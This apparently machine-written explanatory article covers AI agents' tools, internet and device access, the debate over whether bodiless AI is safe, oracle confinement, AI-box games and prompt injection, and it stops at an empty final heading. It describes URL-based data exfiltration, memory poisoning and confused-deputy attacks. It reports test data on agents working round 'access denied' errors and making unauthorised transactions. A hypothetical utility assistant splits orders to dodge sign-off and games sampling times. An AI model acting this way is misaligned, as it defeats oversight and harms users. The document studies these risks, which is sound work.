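# AI systems with internet access, sensors and control of physical devices, and whether digital-only systems are safe

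## How an AI system's output reaches the world

An artificial intelligence (AI) system built on a large language model produces text, which affects the world only when a person, program or device acts on it. A person may follow an answer, a program may run a line of output as a command, and a controller may use a number in the output to set a motor's speed. Developers now connect models to web browsers, email accounts, payment services and, in some settings, machines. The harm a system could do depends on these connections as well as on the model.

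Many AI systems in use are digital-only. They don't directly control physical devices, but they may exchange text, code or data with people and computers. People often think such systems are safe because they have no body. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists this among the objections that any account of catastrophic AI risk has to answer. Whether the objection holds depends on how a system's output can affect the world.

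### The action loop

An agent is an AI model run in a loop in which it chooses actions, sees the results and chooses again. The model itself only generates text. Engineers call the ordinary software around it the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (United Nations University, 2026) gives the harness a broad scope, covering the context the model receives, the actions it proposes, the tools it uses and the effects it has outside itself.

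Suppose an office worker asks an agent to warn a customer about a late delivery. The loop runs as follows.

1. The harness assembles a prompt from the worker's request, some standing instructions and a description of each available tool.
2. The model generates text that includes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. Here it might request a search of the order database for the customer's name.
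3. The harness reads the request and checks whether the agent's credentials allow the operation. Some harnesses also stop at this point to ask a person for approval. If the request passes, the software runs the search.
4. The result, a delivery date or perhaps an error message, goes back into the prompt as new text.
5. The model runs again on the longer prompt and produces another tool call, this time to send an email. The cycle ends when the model gives a final answer, when the harness reaches a limit on steps, or when a person intervenes.

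Unlike a fixed script, an agent can use the result of one action to choose the next. If the database returns two customers with the same name, the model can look for a postcode in its next tool call. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the same pattern for failures. The harness feeds the error message back to the model, which may correct its inputs, try a different tool or tell the user. This makes agents much more useful, but a refusal for lack of permission enters the prompt in the same form as a broken connection, so the model may treat it as another obstacle to get round.

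The check in step 3 varies considerably. Van Duijn and colleagues recommend a pause for human confirmation before high-stakes actions such as a financial transaction. But operators can loosen this check. Stein (2026) points out in *How are AI agents used?* that users can set Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, to complete many steps from a single prompt, and that one of its modes skips permission requests.

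### What a model can do and what it can reach

A capability is something a system can do under ideal conditions. An affordance is an opportunity to affect the world that the system's environment gives it, and a permission is an operation its credentials allow. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), an Apollo Research report that proposes setting limits by affordance, illustrates the difference with everyday services. A model may be able to write a persuasive email, but it cannot send one without access to a mail system. An agent with access to a social media site may have permission to read posts but not to publish them, and an agent with permission to publish cannot do so if it cannot reach the site.

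Operators can change an AI system's access without changing the model or its capabilities. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) gives the example of an imaginary assistant at an intelligence agency. An analyst with a "secret" clearance asks it to summarise handwritten notes from a "top secret" briefing, and some lines of the notes have no classification mark. The paper lists four affordances, including the notes and the agency's networks, and ten permissions. Removing two of these permissions, to write new marks into the notes and to summarise unmarked lines, blocks all three wrong responses in the example but still allows the right one. The example covers only one invented question and assumes that the agency can enforce the restrictions.

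Sensors and actuators are the two kinds of affordance that connect a system to physical things. A sensor, such as a camera, microphone or location tracker, feeds the system measurements of the physical world. An actuator, such as a motor, valve or lock, turns a command into a physical effect. The loop stays the same with either one, because a sensor reading enters the prompt as text or data and a command to an actuator leaves as a tool call.

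Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* warns that attackers can exploit even a well-trained model through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

### Three sources of harm

Harm can come from misuse, mistakes or misalignment. In misuse, someone directs a system towards a harmful end, either as its user or by tampering with what it reads. A mistake is an action that serves nobody's purpose, such as an order with a misplaced decimal point. Misalignment is researchers' term for a system pursuing goals that differ from those of its operators. It doesn't require hostility, because a system can learn in training to favour whatever scored well, which may differ from what its operators wanted.

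Stein links attacks through planted text, mistakes and misalignment to the tools an agent has. An attacker who plants text needs an agent that reads untrusted material and has a tool worth hijacking, such as one that sends email or cryptocurrency. For mistakes and misalignment, Stein argues that the model determines the agent's tendency to go wrong, while its tools determine whether that leads to a harmful act. An agent with only analysis tools could still deceive its user, but could not take further action itself. Stein also describes structural risk, the combined effects of many agents acting at once, as mostly theoretical so far.

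A wrong chemical order may come from a bribed employee, a misread label or an AI system that learned to put savings above everything else, and these causes can look alike from outside. They differ in whether they avoid safeguards. An accidental error, such as a misplaced decimal point, is as likely to occur where someone is checking as where nobody is, but a dishonest employee will choose a step that nobody checks. A misaligned system might do the same if it can tell which actions people review.

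### A water utility at four levels of access

A hypothetical water utility spends too much on treatment chemicals, and its operations manager asks an AI assistant to cut the bill by 10% without breaking any water-quality rules.

If the assistant can only answer in text, it sees what the manager pastes in and replies with advice. It might average a year of chlorine doses and recommend one figure for every month, although chlorine disinfects more slowly in cold water. It might leave out a caveat because its training favoured answers that users liked. A dishonest manager could ask it to word a report so that low doses look routine. In each case a person has to act on the output, and an experienced plant operator may well notice the problem. A table comparing types of AI system in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists the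 external impact of a standalone language model as textual only. That describes the software correctly but leaves out the manager, who has the authority to change the dose.

Read-only web access lets the assistant look up prices and regulations but not buy anything. It also exposes the assistant to errors that other people have made or planted. The assistant may rely on a limit from another country's rules, or a supplier could hide an instruction on its price page for AI systems to rank its product first. This is called prompt injection, in which an agent finds instructions hidden in content it reads and follows them as if they came from its user. Searches can also leak information. If the assistant searches for a replacement for a named chemical at a named plant, the search provider learns something about that plant.

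Once an AI assistant at a water utility has accounts and a means of payment, it can affect the physical world through what it orders and cancels. It might buy a year's supply of liquid chlorine bleach to get a bulk discount, though bleach loses strength in storage. It might cancel the contract for the phosphate that keeps old pipes from releasing lead, because phosphate is a cost and the harm would take months to appear. To meet its target, it might split a large order into several small ones, each below the sum that needs a manager's signature. Someone who has stolen the assistant's login could divert payments. Staff at the loading bay may catch a wrong delivery, but their inspections won't reveal that an order was cancelled.

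Once the assistant controls the dosing pumps, no person stands between its output and the water. The pumps are actuators, and a chlorine analyser downstream is the sensor. If the analyser drifts and reads too high, the assistant lowers the dose, gets another reading that looks safe and lowers it again. An intruder who takes over the assistant no longer has to persuade anyone. The assistant could also satisfy an instruction while defeating its purpose. If the laboratory takes its samples at nine each morning, the cheapest plan that passes every test is to dose properly before nine and sparingly for the rest of the day. Independent alarms and fixed limits on the pumps could stop much of this if the assistant cannot alter them.

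### Expected harm

A simple product helps to compare the four arrangements:

expected harm = actions taken × share that are harmful × share not caught × average damage

The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic. For the text-only and read-only assistants, an action is a recommendation sent to staff. For the pump controller, an action is a dose adjustment, which it makes every ten minutes, or 52,560 times a year.

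| Access | Actions a year | Share harmful | Share not caught | Average damage | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers only | 500 | 1% | 5% | $2,000 | $500 |
| Read-only web | 500 | 2% | 10% | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Accounts and payments | 3,000 | 1% | 20% | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| Dosing pumps | 52,560 | 0.1% | 10% | $50,000 | $262,800 |

In this example, the pump controller is ten times as reliable per action as the purchasing assistant, and supervisors catch a larger share of its errors. Its expected harm is still almost nine times as high, because it acts much more often and each uncaught error does more damage. A better model lowers the share of harmful actions. Access mostly determines how many actions the system takes and how much damage its errors do, and it can also weaken the checks by removing the people who would catch errors.

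The formula can mislead in at least two ways. An average damage of $50,000 could mean that every uncaught error costs about that much, or that one in a thousand costs $50 million and the others nothing, and a utility would prepare very differently for the two. The share not caught is also hard to estimate. Suppose the utility gets its 10% by planting random errors and counting how many go uncaught, but a tenth of the real harmful actions come from an intruder who knows where the alarms are and evades them all. The true share is then 19% (a tenth of the accidental errors, plus all of the intruder's actions), and expected harm rises to about $499,000.

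### The tools that agents have

Real values for these terms are scarce. The best public evidence on what agents can reach is a study that Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, released in March 2026. It covers tools that developers publish through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting models to outside software. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools.

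Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and the registry Smithery, and found 73,338 possible servers. Stein then removed duplicates and projects with no GitHub stars, and used a language model to filter out documentation and unrelated code. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

The same language model sorted each tool by its direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. Opening a file counts as perception, while editing the file, sending email and steering a drone count as action. Human validators with postgraduate training in machine learning labelled samples independently and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

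About half of the published tools are still for perception, and 36% are for action. But action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the sixteen months, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies. Most of the growth came from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. The number of public tools rose from roughly 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, while monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million.

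These figures measure what developers install, not what agents do. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download records, and the method treats each download as one use of every tool on the server. The 65% is therefore reasonable evidence that developers increasingly equip agents to act, but it doesn't measure how many actions agents take, which the formula requires.

Most of this activity is also far removed from controlling equipment such as a dosing pump. Software development and other computing work accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Some higher-stakes uses are growing fast. The number of servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, and Stein found others for managing medication and navigating drones. Even in high-stakes occupations, the tools tended to do the less consequential tasks, such as processing medical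 images rather than authorising prescriptions. Stein treats the findings as a lower bound because organisations also build tools that they never publish. For example, the data would not include a connection that a utility wrote for its own pumps.

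## The argument over whether software without a body can be dangerous

The text-only assistant at the water utility could not lower a chlorine dose by itself. A manager had to read its advice, believe it and change a setting. People who think software is safe without a body have in mind this dependence on a person.

### The case for safety

Software cannot lift, pour or carry anything, so it can act on the physical world only through people or through machines that people built and can disconnect. People supply the electricity, cooling and spare parts that its computers need, and its operators can switch it off. A large AI model is also harder to hide than a criminal, because it runs in a data centre that has an address and electricity bills.

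A computer virus or a wrong medical answer can hurt people, so software is not harmless even without a body. A more defensible claim is that software can do only as much damage as people allow, because people control all the physical means of acting and can take any of them away.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give this claim a theoretical basis in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay that compares AI with electricity and the internet. They argue that the word "intelligence" confuses capability with power (discussed in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. A chess program can be far more capable than any human player and still have no power, because it is connected only to a chessboard. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep most of the control even when AI is much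 more advanced, and supervising AI to become a growing part of people's jobs.

*Existential and/or Normal Technology* compares two accounts of how rising AI capability might lead to a loss of control. According to the essay, people who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, assume that a more capable model will more or less inevitably become more powerful, so they concentrate on the model. Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume this, and look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation. For example, a bank decides whether a model may approve loans, and a regulator can overrule the bank. On this view, most of the risk lies in the power that people grant, so withholding a permission would do more for safety than trying to perfect the model's goals.

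The essay forecasts what its authors consider the median outcome. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor do not apply their division of labour to superintelligent AI, a concept they regard as incoherent. The essay therefore gives little guidance to someone who thinks such a system is possible and wants to know whether people could control it.

Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, draws a similar distinction using politics. If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, Patel writes, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel argues that real power comes more from having the authority and trust to make many people cooperate than from brilliant scheming. This is a good objection to the idea that a clever enough system would automatically take over, but it also counts against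 the claim that software without a body is safe. A head of state acts almost entirely through orders, speeches and other words, and other people do the physical work. If power consists mostly of authority and trust, an AI system's lack of a body is a minor handicap, and its lack of authority is a much larger one unless it can acquire some or work through a person who already has it.

### The reply and its premises

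In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. They answer the claim that software without a body can't be dangerous in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the book's website, mainly by comparing AIs with people who work through a computer. Their argument can be written as the following premises and conclusion.

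1. Text and code already move money, machines and people.
2. Remote workers and hackers affect the world through a computer, without being physically present.
3. A capable enough AI system with the same connections could do whatever a remote worker or hacker can do.
4. Therefore, lacking a body removes only direct physical action, and the system could still get people or machines to act for it.

Text and code clearly have physical effects. Banks move money on electronic instructions, and warehouses ship goods when orders arrive. The website also mentions two cases involving language models. In one, models planned an interactive storytelling event and invited people to it. In the other, hundreds of people turned up for a Halloween parade that did not exist, although the model involved had not been trying to gather a crowd. Both incidents were minor, and neither involved a system working against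 anyone, but they show that a model's text can bring people to a physical place.

The comparison with remote workers is also sound, but it leaves out the access and legal accountability that come with a job. An accountant who works from home can pay suppliers because an employer hired her, gave her a login and could take her to court if the money disappeared. An AI system with the same skills but no login could not pay them. The distinction between capability and power applies here too. Hackers matter to the argument because they obtain access that nobody granted. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that a system without formal authority could get human help by paying people, blackmailing them, tricking them or simply asking. They compare such a system to crime bosses who ran their organisations from prison.

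The third premise depends on future capability. AI agents already do some remote work, but "whatever a remote worker can do" includes jobs that last for months and depend on colleagues' trust. Test results can mislead here. Narayanan, in slides on the normal-technology view, points out that a model can pass the bar exam but that lawyers don't answer bar exam questions all day. He also describes a gap between capability and reliability, which matters more as jobs get longer. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 200-step job without error only about 13% of the time (0.99^200), unless it notices and fixes its mistakes. Better reliability and error correction would make the premise more plausible, and the premise doesn't require a system to be more intelligent than people.

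If all three premises hold, the conclusion follows, but it is a modest one. Most remote workers could not cause a catastrophe even if they wanted to. Their colleagues would notice, their employer would dismiss them and the police might arrest them. An argument that software could cause a catastrophe needs further premises about scale, speed and the ability to avoid being stopped. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper on confining advanced AI, supplies some of these. Once developers have trained software in a skill, they can copy it as often as they like, and the copies could work together better than any human committee. The paper also considers a system that reasons a thousand times faster than a person, which would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. It would still have to wait for deliveries and laboratory cultures, so its speed would help most with work done entirely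 on computers.

Switching a system off works as a safeguard only if operators notice the problem, can reach every running copy and are willing to lose the service. The last condition can fail even when the system is not hostile. When OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, many of them demanded it back, which Yudkowsky and Soares say surprised some OpenAI researchers. The paper on confining AI raises a more serious possibility, that an economy might depend on a system so heavily that people would not dare to turn it off. Shutdown also does not undo what the system has already done, such as paying a thief or publishing private medical records.

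Depending on people for electricity and repairs restrains an AI system only if it is trying to stay in operation. A purchasing assistant that cancels the wrong contract does damage even if its power is then cut off. A system with long-term plans would need to keep the people who power and repair it alive and cooperative, or replace them with machines, which is much harder than sending harmful messages.

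### Oracles, or systems that only answer questions

If AI systems do harm through their connections to the world, one possible precaution is to remove nearly all of those connections. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined this idea in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), which discusses an "oracle AI" that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

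*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to their paper, sorts the possible precautions into limits on what the system can do, checks that might catch it misbehaving, and attempts to give it safe motives. To limit the system physically, developers could put the computer in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and bury it in a concrete bunker with explosives that a human gatekeeper could set off. The paper recommends simple barriers over sophisticated ones, because an AI system without limbs can't break down a wall but might find a way through an advanced electronic lock.

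Developers could also restrict how much the system can communicate. If an oracle may only answer "yes", "no" or "undetermined", each answer carries at most 1.6 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 3). A hundred such answers carry less than 160 bits, about as much as 20 typed characters in a standard computer encoding. That leaves very little room for manipulative argument. Allowing the oracle to give a probability to three significant figures raises the limit to roughly ten bits an answer. But short answers can still be false, and one false "yes" when asked whether a reactor design is safe could do enormous damage.

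Resetting the system after every question would prevent some long-term plans. Restricting what the system learns is less certain to work, according to the paper, because every question reveals something about the people who ask it, and they may not realise how much.

Random testing is the most promising of the proposed checks. Suppose people ask an oracle 10,000 questions, all of which they could solve themselves given enough time. After it has answered, they choose 1,000 of the answers at random, check them thoroughly and find no errors. They can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all the answers are wrong, although that means almost 30 could still be wrong. They have to choose the sample afterwards, because a system that could recognise a test question might answer it differently. The result also applies only to questions whose answers people can check, whereas they would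 most want an oracle's help with questions they cannot solve.

Another check is to put the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate. To deceive people, they would all have to invent the same lie. This works less well if the oracles share training data or goals, since they might then make the same false statement without coordinating. The paper also discusses leaving tempting resources where the system is forbidden to go and watching whether it takes them. According to the paper, this trick should work during early development but would be nearly useless against a superintelligent system, which would recognise the trap.

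The remaining approach is to design the oracle's goals so that it stays confined and answers truthfully. According to the companion paper, training a system through rewards is much easier than writing down exactly what it should value, but makes it much harder to find out what the system has learned. An explicit rule that confines the oracle to its box is hard to write because it must define the oracle in a way that covers copies of its code, slightly altered copies and different programs that behave the same way.

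Despite these doubts, the paper argues that oracles are worth pursuing. Physical confinement would remove many of the ways a system could cause harm, even if it could still persuade people. People might also find it easier to agree on a safe oracle than on a safe autonomous AI. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would build very different values into a system that acted on its own, but all of them would want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately. This argument is more convincing for engineering questions than for political and moral ones, where it may underestimate how much people disagree about which answers are accurate.

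People also disagree about how passive an oracle is. *Oracle AI*, an Alignment Forum page, presents the objection that a system must search among many possible beliefs to find the correct ones, and that this search is already an optimisation process with a goal. The objection shows that answering questions involves more than looking up answers in a list, but not that the system would seek control over anything outside the question. Whether it would depends on how its developers trained it and on whether influencing the world would improve its score.

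### Answers that people cannot check

The more serious problem with oracles is what people do with their answers. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that may speak to only one person, Alice. People hope to get extraordinary new technology from it, but to build that technology, Alice must carry out many steps she doesn't fully understand. The AI can then act in the physical world through her, without a robot or even an internet connection.

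In this argument, Alice follows the AI's instructions because that is her job, so the AI doesn't need to persuade her of anything she would normally resist. Suppose a sealed system designs a coating to stop water pipes from corroding. The utility tests the coated pipes for lead and other known contaminants over six months, and they pass. If the coating breaks down after ten years into a compound nobody tested for, the workers who installed it will have spread the problem across the city. The flaw could be an honest error, or a system with harmful goals could have put it there deliberately. The companion paper on oracles warns of such hidden flaws in otherwise brilliant technology.

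Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI unable to affect the world is safe but useless, and that people lose the safety once they put it to use. That is too strong as a general rule, because some answers are hard to find but easy to check. If a system reports that 8,051 is the product of 83 and 97, anyone can confirm this by multiplying, without knowing how the system found the factors. A program can check a mathematical proof line by line if the proof is written in a suitable formal language. In such cases people can gain from a system they don't trust. They still have to make sure they asked the right question, since a correct proof of the wrong theorem could mislead an engineer.

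Most practical designs are much harder to check than a multiplication. Engineers can test a bridge with loads, and they understand many of the ways it might fail. A new drug interacts with a body that nobody fully understands, and rare side effects may appear only after millions of people have taken it. The danger from an isolated system therefore depends heavily on the gap between what it can design and what people can verify. As systems become more capable, this gap could grow even if their isolation stays perfect.

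Predictions raise a separate problem because they can alter what they predict. If a trusted oracle announces that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and bring it down. A system scored on accuracy could learn to favour self-fulfilling predictions. To avoid this, Armstrong later proposed a "counterfactual oracle", which chooses its answer as if nobody would read it. In randomly chosen rounds, software hides the answer and later compares it with what happened. Only these rounds count towards the system's score, so it cannot raise its score by manipulating readers. But the method works best for questions whose answers people can later observe, and it offers little protection against a mistake in the design of a drug.

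Even an AI system that only answers questions, and answers them truthfully, could be dangerous if the wrong person used it. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence is that it would confer power and make dangerous technologies easier to create, whether or not the system itself gets out of control. An isolated system could correctly explain how to make a new weapon while obeying its operators and remaining isolated. Its lack of a body would not prevent this kind of misuse, because the user could do the physical work. Nielsen thinks that many people find a rogue AI implausible and mistakenly dismiss the whole risk as a result.

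### The AI-box role-plays

In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky tried to test whether an AI could escape confinement through conversation alone. He played a boxed AI in a private text chat, while a volunteer played the gatekeeper and decided whether to let it out. According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, he persuaded the gatekeeper in three of five games, even though gatekeepers would receive $10 for refusing. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky recalls a game in which the other player staked $20 and lost it. He denies using a trick such as offering the gatekeeper $21 to give in. Justin Corwin, who also took part in these early experiments, played 26 games.

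The games are weak evidence. Neither man published the conversations, so outsiders can't tell what persuaded the gatekeepers. The winning argument might have worked on a trained guard, or it might have depended on the game itself, for instance by suggesting that a surprising result would make people take AI risk more seriously. The gatekeepers were also volunteers who were already interested in the subject and risked very little money. Someone guarding a dangerous system would face different pressures and would ideally have colleagues to consult.

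Five games would be too few even if the players had been chosen at random. With three successes in five games, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. Corwin's longer series reduces this uncertainty, but it doesn't solve the problem of the missing transcripts or of the unusual choice of players, whose results give a poor estimate for professional guards.

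The games could overstate or understate the risk that an AI would persuade a gatekeeper to release it. Real gatekeepers might be more careful than volunteers, but an advanced AI might argue better than Yudkowsky and have months to do it. The games are evidence against the claim that nobody who intended to refuse could ever be persuaded, but they cannot show how likely persuasion is. Controlled experiments on AI persuasion have since given researchers better evidence.

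### Who would pay for isolation

Even if isolation worked perfectly, developers would still have to choose it, and their products would lose most of the uses customers pay for. An assistant has to read email to answer it, and a programming agent has to run code to test its own work. Companies have connected their systems to the internet and to users' email, photographs and calendars because this made the products more useful and more profitable. *If Anyone Builds It* contrasts this with an older debate in which sceptics assumed that nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if one company kept its AI tightly confined, a more reckless company would take the lead.

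Isolation works only if every developer maintains it. If ten developers each have a 95% chance of keeping their most dangerous system isolated, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten do so is only about 60%. With twenty developers it falls to about 36%. In practice the decisions would not be independent. One company's success with a connected product puts pressure on the others to follow, while a law or a frightening accident could make all of them more cautious.

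The problem is worse when a developer pays for only part of the damage its system causes. For example, connecting a system might earn its developer an extra $10 million and cause expected damage of $50 million. If the developer had to pay a tenth of the damage, it would gain $5 million by connecting the system, while everyone else would lose $45 million. If the law made the developer pay for all the damage, it would lose $40 million and have good reason to keep the system isolated. The incentive to connect therefore depends partly on rules that governments can change. Liability is less effective against a disaster large enough to bankrupt the developer, since the developer cannot pay more than it has.

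Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about a general race. When they wrote their essay, they saw fierce competition between the United States and China to develop models but no similar rush to adopt AI haphazardly. They expect races to differ between sectors and want regulators to address each one separately. They also compare AI accidents with those in nuclear power, where local harm led to a powerful public backlash. But they accept part of the incentive argument. They write that if a person has to approve every action an AI system takes, usually either that person approves actions without real scrutiny or a less safe competitor wins the business.

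The evidence since then is mixed. The rapid growth Stein found in public tools for agents and the shift in downloads towards tools that act both fit the prediction that developers would connect their systems as soon as it became useful. But some laboratories chose in 2026 to disconnect systems at their own expense, so developers do not always give in to commercial pressure. A company's voluntary decision to disconnect protects people only from its own systems.

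### How much strict isolation would protect

The incentive argument concerns whether developers will isolate their systems, and it gives no reason to think an isolated system would be dangerous. The case that such a system would be safe is fairly strong. For example, a model could run on a computer with no network connection and work from stored documents. Its memory would be erased after each task, and a few trained people would read its output. It could not make purchases, and no one could take it over through a web page. A person would have a chance to notice its mistakes before they had any effect. If the system were no more capable than the staff reviewing its work, these conditions would prevent most of the harms in the water utility example.

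Critics of boxing accept much of this. *If Anyone Builds It* grants that a computer buried in concrete, with nobody allowed near it, would have no effect on the world. The companion paper on oracles lists many doubts about them but still calls them strictly safer than general AIs. The remaining disagreement is mostly about systems that are more capable than the people checking them and that produce designs those people intend to act on.

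A strictly isolated system therefore seems likely to be safe in most cases, provided that its operators maintain the isolation and its users mean no harm. Even so, the rare failures may do a lot of damage. A pharmaceutical company could ask a sealed system 999 routine questions without trouble, then use a flawed answer to the thousandth to make a vaccine for a hundred million people.

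## What internet access adds

An isolated system can affect the world only through the people who read its answers. A system with internet access can also send output directly to websites, companies and strangers, and receive text from them. Internet access consists of several powers, which an operator can grant separately.

### Eight online powers

| Power | Harm it makes possible | Can people undo it? |
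|---|---|---|
| Reading pages | The agent believes false or planted text, or its requests reveal private information | They can correct the error, but they can't take back what a request revealed |
| Submitting forms | Wrong orders, applications or cancellations in the user's name | Often, if they notice before a deadline and the recipient agrees |
| Opening accounts | Fake identities, spam and unwanted contracts | The service can close the account, but copies of its posts may survive |
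| Sending messages | Leaks, fraud, harassment and false statements | No, because the recipient has a copy; an apology or correction may limit the damage |
| Spending money | Theft and waste | Card payments often, bank transfers sometimes, cryptocurrency rarely |
| Publishing software | Faulty or malicious code runs on strangers' computers | The publisher can withdraw it, but not from every computer that already has it |
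| Renting computers | Large bills, attacks on other people and programs that the operator doesn't know about | The rental company can stop the machine once somebody finds it |
| Calling other AI systems | Errors and planted instructions spread, and it becomes harder to trace who decided what | It depends on what the other systems did |

A web browser gives an agent many of these powers at once. Anthropic notes that browser agents can open web addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, and that an attacker who influences the agent can exploit all of these actions.

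Whether people can undo an action depends largely on who controls the result. Once an email reaches a stranger's inbox, for example, the user can't delete it as she could a wrong entry in her own calendar. In *From Thinker to Society*, a survey of agent security, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn that an invented fact can lead an agent to make an irreversible transfer of money, whereas in a chatbot's answer it would only misinform someone.

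OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, measures how often the company's agents use such powers in ways the user did not authorise. Testers gave Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, jobs in realistic email, messaging, browsing and sales software. They deliberately made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every job had a safe solution. In some runs they also gave the model a confirmation policy, which set out when it should stop and ask the user.

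| Unwanted outcome | Sol | Sol with policy | Astra | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Astra did much better than Sol, and both would probably make errors less often in ordinary use because OpenAI chose difficult cases. But Astra's most common remaining errors involved transactions and data leaks, which are often hard to reverse. The confirmation policy did not reduce Astra's leaks.

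### Why reading a page also sends information

An agent that is only allowed to read web pages still sends information out, because it has to request each page. The request contains the page's address, and the website's owner can usually also see the time and the network address of the computer that made the request. If a user wants tomorrow's weather in Leeds, the agent may put "Leeds" in the address it requests, so the site's owner learns that someone asked about Leeds. For a medical question, the list of pages the agent opened could reveal the user's diagnosis.

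An attacker can exploit an agent's internet access with a page that asks the agent to add private information to a web address on the attacker's site and open it. The attacker then reads the information in the site's logs. Simon Willison, a programmer who has followed this kind of attack for years, points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that loading an image or giving the user a link to click can send data out in the same way.

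One such leak came to light in July 2026. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes how Ayush Paul got Anthropic's Claude to disclose a user's name, home city and employer. Claude disclosed them through the addresses of the pages it opened, without sending a message or filling in a form. Anthropic had already restricted which addresses Claude could open, and it has since tightened the restriction to close this gap.

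Some web requests change things as well as retrieve information. Opening a link in an email may confirm a booking or remove the user from a mailing list. An agent that opens every link in an inbox could do either by accident, even if its operator thinks it can only read.

### How the powers combine

Suppose the water utility gives its assistant an email address and the ability to fill in web forms. Many websites accept control of an email address as proof of identity, so the assistant can open an account by filling in a form and clicking the confirmation link. With the account it can publish posts or software. If the account comes with free credit or a saved card, it can also spend money. An account with a cloud provider, a company that rents out computers, lets it run programs on machines that the utility never set up. Password resets also arrive by email, so an agent that can read a person's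 inbox may be able to get into that person's other accounts.

An operator who reviews permissions one at a time can easily miss this. The utility might refuse its assistant a payment card but let it read the purchasing department's inbox. If a chemical supplier emails login links to its customers and keeps their cards on file, the assistant can buy chemicals anyway. Zhang and colleagues describe the general problem as unsafe chains of actions, in which each step looks harmless but the sequence does damage. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) argues that each component added to make an agent more capable also gives attackers something new to exploit.

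Many services try to break these chains by asking for a phone number, an identity document or the solution to a puzzle. These checks stop many automated sign-ups, but they protect less against an agent working for a real customer, because the customer may already have passed them.

An agent with several powers also has more ways to get around a refusal. OpenAI tested how its models respond to barriers such as an "access denied" error. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. Most of these cases were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the tests without the outside controls that might have blocked the attempts.

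An agent with internet access can also act through other AI systems. If it cannot make payments, it might ask an agent that can. Security researchers call the second agent a confused deputy if it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none. To study contact between agents, OpenAI gave models a browsing task with a simulated message board, where messages encouraged them to disclose private information or approve improper access. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so Sol's result shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is.

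### Instructions hidden in web pages

Internet access also exposes a system to text that strangers have written. This makes prompt injection possible, because a language model receives the user's instructions and the contents of web pages in the same stream of text. Developers can label a web page as untrusted, but the label is just more text in the same stream. They can train the model to respect such labels, but they can't guarantee that it always will.

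Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A badly written website might insert whatever a visitor types into a database command. A visitor could then type a command in the box meant for a name, and the database would run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, but they have no equally reliable method for language models, which are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language. OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

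The victim of a prompt injection is usually the user, who often can't see the planted text, for instance because it is white on a white background. In jailbreaking, by contrast, the user is the attacker and tries to make a model break its own rules. Willison thinks developers who confuse the two tend to ignore injection because they assume the worst outcome is an embarrassing answer.

A successful injection can also outlast the task in which it happens. Some agents save notes, and planted text can end up in those notes and influence the agent's work weeks later. Su and colleagues call this memory poisoning. An injection can also reach household devices that an agent controls.

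### Three conditions for stealing data

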